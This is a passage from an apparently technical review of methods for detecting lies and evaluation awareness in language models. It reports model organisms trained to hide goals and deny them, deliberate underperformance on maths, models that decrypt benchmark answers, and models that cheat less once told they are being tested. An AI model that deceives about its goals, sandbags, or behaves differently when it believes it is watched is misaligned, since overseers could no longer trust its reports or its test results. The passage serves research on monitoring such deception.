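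Their scoring method removes some differences between models. After the denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two scores. Suppose a linear probe computes w·h + b, and an organism's training adds the same vector d to the hidden states h₁ and h₂ of the two versions. The difference is then w·(h₁ + d) − w·(h₂ + d) = w·(h₁ − h₂), so d has no effect. The axial probe is not linear, so d may not cancel exactly.

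Testing within each organism avoids the problem. For eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC measured how well the same probe separated lies about the organism's own goal from honest denials of goals it does not have. It was 0.90 or higher for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths organism. The probe cannot separate lies from honest denials here by recognising the organism, but it might do so by recognising the topic, because each organism's lies all concern one goal and its honest denials concern others.

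The eighth organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, controls for both. It recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to users who ask about renting graphics processors, but only if the system prompt lists them as enterprise customers. For free customers, it behaves like the original model. The same weights can therefore produce either a lie or an honest denial in response to the same question, depending on one word in the prompt.

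With enterprise customers, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal almost perfectly from honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.997). At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of the honest denials, it caught 94 percent of the lies. With free customers, the same threshold flagged only 2 percent of the denials about Bird Labs. This is the study's best evidence that a probe can detect something about a lie beyond the model's identity and the topic.

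The AUROC with free customers was still 0.745, although those denials should have been as honest as the others. Denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher even when they were true, so the topic or a trace of the training must affect the score too. The control also covers only one organism.

Detecting a lie may not require hidden states, even when the text contains no sign of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues also computed a score from the probabilities that the organism gave to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Although the organisms' visible answers were denials, this score had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms, the same as the axial probe, which reads hidden states. At a 2 percent false-positive rate, the score caught a median of 39 percent of the lies, and the probe caught 40 percent.

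### Whether the second study answers the first

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in a setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. Both studies used seven of the same organisms, so different models cannot explain the whole disagreement, although Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the Qwen 3.6 versions, while Cooney and colleagues averaged over both generations.

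The table compares AUROC on those seven. The DYL figures for each group are approximate because Hollinsworth and colleagues read them off a chart. They report the second column as their direct comparison. The last column averages their separate results for transcripts without the reasoning.

| Organisms | DYL probe | Axial probe, with reasoning | Axial probe, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
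| Citations, self-promotion, animals, flattery | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gender (two organisms) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median of all seven | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The axial probe clearly did better on the first four organisms. On the gender organisms, it had an advantage only when it had access to the reasoning, which states the secret outright. On the maths organism, the older probe did better with or without access to the reasoning. Neither column is a perfect match for the DYL results, because Cooney and colleagues let the organism write new reasoning before it answered the follow-up question.

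The design of the axial probe accounts for much of its lead. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes that read a single layer, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Three other differences could explain the rest, but they did not test these separately:

- Cooney and colleagues trained the DYL probe on each organism's answers about which country a city is in. FIBS covers 28 kinds of material, and about three-quarters of its transcripts end with a follow-up question, often about whether the previous answer was true.
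- The DYL probe reads the organism's reply to a question about lying. In the direct comparison, the axial probe reads the denial itself.
- For a gender organism, Cooney and colleagues used honest answers to similar questions, such as whether it knows the user's age. Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of the other organisms' goals, which are further from the lies in topic and may be easier to separate from them.

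Both studies also select lies using the model's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the instructions that Cooney and colleagues had written for their judge. They kept only the lies that Haiku flagged and the honest denials that it did not, so its ratings would separate the two classes perfectly on this data. The probe worked without seeing the reasoning, but the organism had written about each lie there before telling it. The results do not show whether a probe would detect a lie that the model never wrote about.

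The maths organism shows how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between a detector and a label. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right, because when the organism denies underperforming, it may not believe that it underperforms. They support this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracle also did worst on this organism, but its AUROC was still 0.80, so the organism's hidden states did differ between the supposed lies and the honest denials.

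In a second experiment, they placed an example of the organism's hidden behaviour before the question about its goal, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the example made the organism aware of its goal. But the example added a deliberately wrong maths answer to the transcripts with lies, while the transcripts with honest denials contained ordinary answers on other topics, so the probe could have responded to the wrong answer. They could rule this out by putting the same wrong answer before both kinds of denial.

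## The data used to set an alarm threshold

On the trained model organisms, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The alarm threshold affects balanced accuracy but not AUROC. Cooney and colleagues set it using answers to everyday instructions, which have little in common with a model's denials of a hidden goal. A threshold chosen this way can make an informative detector look useless. It can also make one detector score higher than another that ranks the answers equally well.

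### How a score becomes an alarm

Lies are probably rare in ordinary use, so even a small false positive rate (the share of honest responses that a detector flags) can swamp an operator. If 10 of 10,000 responses are lies, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent raises about 100 false alarms. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate first and then measure the true positive rate. The usual procedure requires no examples of lies:

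1. Collect a calibration set of responses that are presumably innocent.
2. Run the detector on them to get one score per response.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores, so that 1 percent of the responses score above it.
4. Keep the threshold fixed and count how many lies and honest answers in the test exceed it.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as τ = Q₁₋α, the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores, where α is the permitted false positive rate. The paper is about detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but the procedure is the same.

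A small calibration set makes the threshold imprecise. With 200 responses, the top two or three scores determine the threshold for a 1 percent alarm rate, and the true rate on similar responses could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. With 2,000 responses, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. But a larger set doesn't help if the test responses differ in kind from the calibration responses.

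### The Apollo probe and its 1 percent threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probe is trained to distinguish honest prompts from deceptive ones using the hidden states that follow them, and it scores a new response by averaging its scores for each token.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold using responses to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They reported that the probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

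Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the calibration responses, but the probe compares that threshold with a response's average score. When Cooney and colleagues averaged the scores within each response before taking the percentile, the true positive rate on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. They give a corrected figure only for that set.

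The fall means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original one probably flagged more than 1 percent of the Alpaca responses. Pooling single tokens can lower the threshold if the highest-scoring innocent responses are short, because short responses contribute few tokens. Pooling would normally raise the threshold, because single tokens vary more than averages do.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 innocent responses. Ninety-five have 200 tokens each, with half the tokens scoring 0.1 and half scoring 0.3, so each response averages 0.2. The other five have two tokens each and average 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These five are 5 percent of the responses but supply only 10 of the 19,010 tokens, so they barely affect a percentile taken over all tokens pooled together. Suppose also that there are ten lies, three averaging 0.6 and seven averaging 0.85.

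| 99th percentile taken over | Threshold | Innocent responses flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 0.3 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Response averages | 0.8 | 1 of 100 | 7 of 10 |

The error could also have made the probe look worse. If every innocent response had 100 tokens, 98 scoring 0.1 and two scoring 0.9, the pooled threshold would be 0.9 even though every response averaged about 0.12. Correcting the code would then raise the true positive rate. Cooney and colleagues do not report response lengths, so short responses are only a possible explanation for the fall in that rate. A few extreme tokens could also have caused it by raising the average of an otherwise ordinary response.

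According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper warns that the threshold is unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer can greatly alter the share of lies caught. They thank Bilal Chughtai, a co-author of the original paper, for discussion and feedback, but neither their paper nor their online summary includes a reply from the original team.

### How a strict threshold hides a signal

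For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues averaged the scores within each response and set the thresholds of three detectors to flag 1 percent of Alpaca responses. The table compares their median results on the trained organisms with two predictions. Both predictions assume that the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce the measured AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, measured | Predicted if 1 percent of honest test answers are flagged | Predicted at the best threshold |
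|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DYL probe | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is about what a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 should get at such a strict threshold. Such a detector would catch only about 8 percent of the lies, even if the calibration data matched the test data perfectly. A balanced accuracy near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the probe's scores don't separate lies from honest responses.

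The DYL probe has no better AUROC than the Apollo probe, but its balanced accuracy is close to the best that the bell curves allow. Its threshold may have been too low for the new data. To reach a balanced accuracy of 0.65 under the bell-curve model, it would have to flag about 13 percent of the honest answers. Alternatively, some lies may score far above everything else, which would let even a strict threshold catch many of them.

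These calculations are rough. On trivia lies, the Apollo probe's reported median balanced accuracy is 0.85, slightly above the maximum of 0.83 calculated from its AUROC of 0.91 by assuming bell curves. Each median is also taken across 13 organisms, and the organism with the median AUROC may not be the one with the median balanced accuracy.

### When scores drift between calibration and test

Suppose three detectors each score lies two points higher than honest answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so each has an AUROC of 0.92. They differ only in how they score the innocent calibration responses, which are about other subjects.

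| Average calibration score, compared with honest test answers | Honest test answers flagged | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 0.04 percent | 9 percent | 0.55 |
| The same | 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.68 |
| 1 point lower | 9 percent | 75 percent | 0.83 |

The third detector ranks first because its scores rise when the subject changes, which puts both lies and honest answers over the threshold. Its users would get nine times as many false alarms as they planned for.

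*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar discrepancies on Liars' Bench. It tests four detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, each with a threshold that flags 1 percent of 2,000 Alpaca responses. One is a probe trained, like Apollo's, on statements that follow honest or deceptive instructions. The other three are persona directions, which differ in the characters used. Each is the average hidden state while the model plays dishonest characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. The table gives averages over five datasets at layer 20. The share of honest answers flagged is calculated from the other published figures.

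| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.697 | 0.721 | 49 percent | 5 percent |
| Earlier persona direction | 0.750 | 0.534 | 7 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Direction from characters who deny knowledge | 0.863 | 0.559 | 31 percent | 19 percent |
| Direction from both sets of characters | 0.887 | 0.591 | 19 percent | 0.5 percent |

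The detector with the lowest AUROC has the highest balanced accuracy, and a nominal rate of 1 percent ranged from 0.1 to 19 percent in practice. This drift is one cause of the reversal. Another is that the instruction-trained probe ranked honest answers above lies on one of the five datasets, with an AUROC of 0.109. That result greatly lowers the probe's average AUROC, but it affects balanced accuracy less because the threshold is strict. The probe's balanced accuracy on that dataset was 0.500.

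The same dataset also shows that a probe can rank lies above honest answers well and still miss every lie at its threshold. In this dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. At layer 40, the instruction-trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal variance, and the calibration data matched the test data, a threshold set for a 1 percent false positive rate would have caught about 43 percent of the lies.

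The direction from characters who deny knowledge had almost the same AUROC there, 0.919, and a balanced accuracy of 0.910. Its threshold looked better calibrated, but the direction flagged denials of knowledge whether or not they were true. It flagged 88 percent of the lies and 95 percent of the honest denials. Its balanced accuracy stayed high because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

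Some of Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that calibrating on Alpaca does little harm on average. For three detectors at two layers, setting the threshold on each dataset rather than on Alpaca changed mean balanced accuracy by at most 0.033, though this changed which detector came first at layer 40. The choice matters more for the share of lies caught. With the Alpaca threshold, a combined detector that adds a signal for whether the model knows the answer caught 47 percent of lies and flagged 7 percent of honest answers, while the persona direction from both sets of characters caught 41 percent and flagged 3 percent. When both detectors' thresholds were set to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers, the combined detector caught 38 percent of lies and the persona direction caught 47 percent.

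Thresholds transfer poorly outside lie detection too. Tehabsim and colleagues set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12 and 27 percent, depending on the model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes for whether a model is complying with a request, moving each probe between 20 domains. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set to flag 5 percent in one domain flagged a median of 7 percent in another, and at least 26 percent in the worst twentieth of cases.

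### When each metric is fair

AUROC is the better measure of whether a detector's scores contain any information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it because the paper studies what hidden states encode and leaves strict limits on false alarms to later work. AUROC also suits an auditor who plans to read the highest-scoring transcripts first and so needs no fixed threshold. It can also reveal a failure that no choice of threshold would fix. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK for a probe trained with the original Apollo prompts, which means the probe tended to score honest answers above lies.

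However, AUROC averages performance over all false positive rates, including those too high for anyone to accept. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents carrying out everyday tasks, some of which ended with a false report to the user. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 false reports at a 1 percent false positive rate. It caught 21 at 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent.

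Those rates are also more lenient than they look, because the threshold limits false alarms per turn while detections are counted per record. The benchmark's records average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 percent per turn would flag 15 percent of honest 16-turn records, and 5 percent would flag 56 percent. False alarms probably cluster within records, which would lower these figures. The Apollo code had a similar problem, since its threshold came from tokens but the verdict applied to a whole response.

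Balanced accuracy at an Alpaca threshold is a more practical measure. It estimates how well a detector would do if an operator calibrated it on ordinary conversations and then used it on something new. The test is fair if the operator has no data closer to the new use and every detector's threshold is set in the same way. The study by Cooney and colleagues doesn't meet the second condition, because they chose the judge's cut-off of 8 out of 10 by rule of thumb, with no limit on false alarms.

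This difference matters because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the false positive rate and the share of lies caught. Tightening a threshold from 10 to 1 percent false positives therefore gains only 0.045, and usually loses more than that in missed lies. The probes had to be strict, which did little to raise their scores. This can't explain the judge's whole lead on the trained organisms, because the judge's 0.82 is well above the 0.68 calculated from the bell curves for the Apollo probe at its best threshold. But it does make the gap between 0.82 and 0.52 a poor estimate of how much the two detectors differ in what they can distinguish.

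Setting the threshold on innocent data from the test's own domain removes most of the drift. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set thresholds for unsafe-prompt probes on half of a set of 250 safe prompts, and the probes flagged close to the intended 5 percent of the other half. The methods then differed only in the share of unsafe prompts they caught, which ranged from 6.2 to 81.1 percent for probes transferred from elsewhere. Safe prompts are easy to identify, but an audit for hidden goals would need honest denials of such goals for calibration, and the auditor may not know which denials are honest.

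## Evaluation awareness and the look of a test prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used normally. Researchers have tried to detect it with probes that separate benchmark prompts from ordinary users' requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe, which flagged 98.8 percent of benchmark questions as tests. But it also flagged 94.5 percent of ordinary requests that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format, so it was mostly detecting the format.

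### Why safety testers want to detect it

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test might hide a dangerous ability or refuse a request it would normally accept. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts.

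Evaluation awareness is sometimes evident without a probe. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, it identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, up from 12.5 percent.

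Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself suggest a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, give this as a reason for using hidden states instead.

### An early probe and its test data

Nguyen and colleagues built their preferred probe for Llama-3.3-70B from questions such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". As in the lie probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", they took the difference between the hidden states for the two answers as a direction and scored each prompt by the average position of its tokens along it.

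On part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as testing or deployment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers concluded that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. In four sets of prompts designed to test deception, the probe flagged 37, 81, 94 and 100 percent of the prompts as tests. If the probe measures awareness, models can already tell that most of these scenarios are artificial.

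The two halves of the SAD data look very different, though. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts from this data that reached an AUROC of 0.993. Unlike the probe, the classifier was trained on the labels, so comparing their scores directly would favour it. But the wording clearly gives away the label, as it did in some hallucination benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that flagged prompts tended to have more structure, and that the probe mistook some users' maths questions for tests.

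### Crossing format with context

Suppose a probe responds only to format and flags every prompt that looks like a benchmark question. The table shows when it is right.

| Format | Prompt from a test | Prompt from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | flagged, correct | flagged, wrong |
| Free-form | not flagged, wrong | not flagged, correct |

If the data contain only benchmark-style tests and free-form ordinary requests, the probe's balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 1. If all four cells hold equal numbers of prompts, the probe flags half of the tests and half of the ordinary requests, so both measures fall to 0.5. If the data contain only free-form tests and benchmark-style ordinary requests, both measures are 0.

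Devbunova filled all four cells and took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of each prompt:

- **Benchmark format, test:** questions from MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems).
- **Free-form, ordinary use:** the first messages of chats in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, selected to match the benchmark questions in length.
- **Benchmark format, ordinary use:** ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
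- **Free-form, test:** the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe was trained only on the first two groups, as is usual, and the paired probe was trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe flagged as tests at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
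|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | benchmark | test | 98.8 percent | 98.5 percent |
| ShareGPT | free-form | ordinary use | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | benchmark | ordinary use | 94.5 percent | 7.2 percent |
| MuTual | free-form | test | 0.0 percent | 100.0 percent |

The standard probe's balanced accuracy is 0.99 on the two groups it trained on and 0.51 on all four groups weighted equally. A detector that responded only to format would get nearly the same scores.

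Further rewrites narrowed down the cue. When DeepSeek-V3 gave the ShareGPT messages an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe flagged almost none of them, so formal language alone did not trigger it. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included answers. Before Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged only 55 to 70 percent of these rewrites, so the leaked answers had made the effect of the multiple-choice format look smaller than it was.

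Of the two mismatched groups, the rewritten requests are better evidence, because they show that changing the format alone can change a prompt's classification from "deployment" to "test". The MuTual prompts are weaker evidence because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to indicate a test, so even a perfect probe for awareness might not flag them.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to recognise the context itself, but the evidence is weak. The test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts, and each group has its own source and style. The MuTual lines, for example, are shorter than the ShareGPT messages. A probe could learn and combine these traits without recognising the context. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, although these prompts also come from tests.

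### Changing the prompts that define the probe

Devbunova varied the prompts used to test a probe, while Noël varied the prompts used to build it. Noël's work followed two studies that disagreed about how probe scores change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. Manek later found the opposite.

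Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs with identical task text. For each pair, Noël took the difference between the average hidden states as a direction and tested it on the SAD data. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, as in the earlier studies.

The table shows three of the pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same test introduction, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

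| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models therefore look more aware, less aware or neither, depending on how the researcher describes ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the results were not just noise from the choice of test items. When Noël split the items into halves and analyzed each half separately, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78.

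Differences between the models explained only 0.8 percent of the variance in scores. Most of the unreliability came from different introductions ranking the models differently, which adding more test items cannot fix. The usual design, with one pair of introductions, had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.541.

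Meaningless directions can also score well. Noël took the data behind Manek's directions and randomly reversed the sign of each difference between hidden states, which removes any consistent meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, partly because the measure uses the best result from many layers and treats an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7.

These results do not refute every claim about size. The correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after the one correction Noël could apply to their data. The exact variance shares come from four models in one family, although the general pattern held in two others. Noël's experiments evaluate a measurement method and do not examine whether models can detect that they are being tested.

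### When format is the model's evidence

A model can usually judge a prompt only by its text, and a question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test. If Llama-3.1-8B took the rewritten ShareGPT messages for exam questions, the probe was right about the model's belief, even though this is scored as an error. The labels record where a prompt came from, so labelling the belief requires separate evidence, as it does with lies.

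Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such evidence with a model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The table shows how often the model added § when the system prompt identified it as one of these models, with and without a further statement about the situation.

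| Prompts | No statement | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 percent | 99.8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| HarmBench | 5.0 percent | 94.3 percent | 0.0 percent |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 percent | 62.1 percent | 0.2 percent |

Without a statement, the model organism relied heavily on format. It almost always marked exam-style questions and rarely marked HarmBench's harmful requests. But a single statement could override the format, so the model wasn't just reacting to multiple-choice questions. Evaluation awareness and sensitivity to format can therefore coexist, at least in a model trained to signal that awareness.

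Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes from the original model to predict whether the organism would add the symbol, and the probes did poorly. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets and was near chance on two of them. Another, based on prompts that announce a user or an evaluator, reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.443 to 0.494 on the other three datasets. Format may explain the high BBH score, because whether a BBH prompt starts with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

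### What steering adds

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. The probe that failed on three of the four datasets was also the most effective direction for steering, so a direction can influence a behaviour without being a good detector of it. Steering the organism towards "evaluation" raised its use of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent.

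In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar split in models without special training. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a user or an evaluator. In all six models they tested, the direction separated MASK prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction encodes format, but the MASK and WildChat prompts still differ in topic, style and length.

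The probe's score poorly predicted whether a model would mention a test on a given prompt. The rank correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. Yet steering towards "evaluation" raised an LLM judge's rating of how clearly the model expressed awareness of being evaluated by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is better evidence than a classification score that the direction is related to evaluation, though steering could work by making the model talk about tests.

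Steering can also change safety behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their ordinary levels nearly eliminated such mentions. It also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. When the researchers preserved the neurons' contribution to a known refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned. A fall in refusals after steering therefore does not prove that the model had been refusing because it recognised a test.

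*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that features related to sycophancy increased measured awareness in GPT-OSS-20B about as much as features related to scheming did, which raises a related doubt about what steering directions represent.

### Behaviour that changes with the stated context

Behavioural experiments can hold the format almost constant and change only what the model is told about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, but Devbunova's and Noël's objections to probes do not apply to it. A probe that responded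 only to format would give nearly the same score with and without the line.

The line in peralice's experiment also mentioned agent behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it could guess what the test was measuring, rather than because of the word "benchmark". Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success on safety tests at OpenAI. Telling it the correct objective changed the results substantially, and telling it a false one changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

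## How to compare detectors without the format choosing the winner

Running the same detectors on the same questions in two formats is the most direct way to test whether a benchmark's format determines which detector wins. The result means little if the rest of the comparison is unsound, so an evaluator has other decisions to make first. The table lists them in order, and the last applies only to lie detection.

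| Step | Fault it prevents | Cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the event to detect | Credit for detecting something else | Agreement with the people who will use the result | Events that nobody can label reliably |
| 2. List what each detector receives | A difference in inputs that looks like a difference in ability | Reading each method's code | Inputs hidden behind a company's interface |
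| 3. Make every detector score the same answer | A score of 0.5 for any method that ignores the answer | Adapting some methods, and extra model calls | Methods that can only score a question |
| 4. Add text-only and length controls | Wording that gives away the label | A small classifier | Cues too subtle for the control |
| 5. Keep items that share a prompt in one split | Memorised questions | Fewer independent items | Different prompts about the same fact |
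| 6. Test on unseen datasets | Learning one benchmark's topics or style | Labelled data from several sources | A fault that all the datasets share |
| 7. Vary the labelling rule | Labels that reward an irrelevant feature, such as length | A second set of labels and some human checks | Errors that all the rules share |
| 8. Set thresholds on data like the intended use | Far more or fewer alarms than planned | Dozens to hundreds of innocent examples | Uses for which no data exist yet |
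| 9. Verify beliefs by more than one route | Mistakes labelled as lies | Several experiments per model, and discarded examples | Lies that no route reveals |

### The event, the inputs and the answer

The event being detected must be defined precisely enough to test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* examines detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. One detector correctly flagged a case of data kept for 400 days, but still flagged it when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or deleted it. They then built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. On this benchmark, all the fast detectors failed, including the researchers' own probe, and only step-by-step reasoning succeeded.

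The list of inputs should cover timing as well as content. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks evaluators to fix eight things before they make a claim about a monitor that reads hidden states:

- the event it targets
- the information available to a text-based rival at the same moment
- the items that must not appear in both training and test data
- the time at which the monitor reads the model
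- the unit that triggers an alarm, such as a message or a whole task
- the rival method
- the calibration data
- the costs

A benchmark that stores one answer per question, like Li and colleagues' *OpenHalDet*, makes it easy to have every detector score the same answer. Methods that ignore the answer are harder to adapt. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy, one such method, to a given claim by classifying each of 25 samples as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and then computing the entropy of the three shares.

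The score now depends on the claim, but it would still fail on many supplied answers. If a model outputs "Paris" in all 25 samples, the claim that the capital of France is Paris has an entropy of 0. So does the claim that it is Berlin, because all 25 samples contradict it. The share of samples that contradict the claim would distinguish the two. The flaw matters less for claims the model generated, because its samples will rarely all contradict them.

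### Controls, splits and unseen datasets

A text-only control should train on the same labels as the probe. On DynaBench, a public compliance benchmark, a word-count classifier that was not given the rule reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reached 0.784. The control should also be simple, such as a classifier based on word counts or length, which has no way to check facts. A large language model given only the text may use facts from its training, so a high score from one would not prove that the wording leaks the label.

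Evaluators can also remove some cues when they build the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their training set by label and controlled for length and number of messages. They also mixed transcripts containing text the tested model wrote with transcripts containing text from elsewhere, to stop probes from using authorship as a shortcut.

Grouping items before splitting them doesn't always change the result. In the compliance study, 68 percent of the test cases shared a rule with the training data, but restricting the test to unseen rules changed AUROC by only 0.006. Leaving out whole datasets made a larger difference. The probe averaged 0.728 across eleven datasets when each was left out of training in turn, compared with 0.849 when training included examples from the dataset being tested.

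A word-count classifier matched the probe's average of 0.728 on the missing datasets, but their scores differed widely on individual datasets. On regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the classifier 0.523. On legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the classifier 0.865. An evaluator should therefore report each dataset separately.

### Labels, thresholds and beliefs

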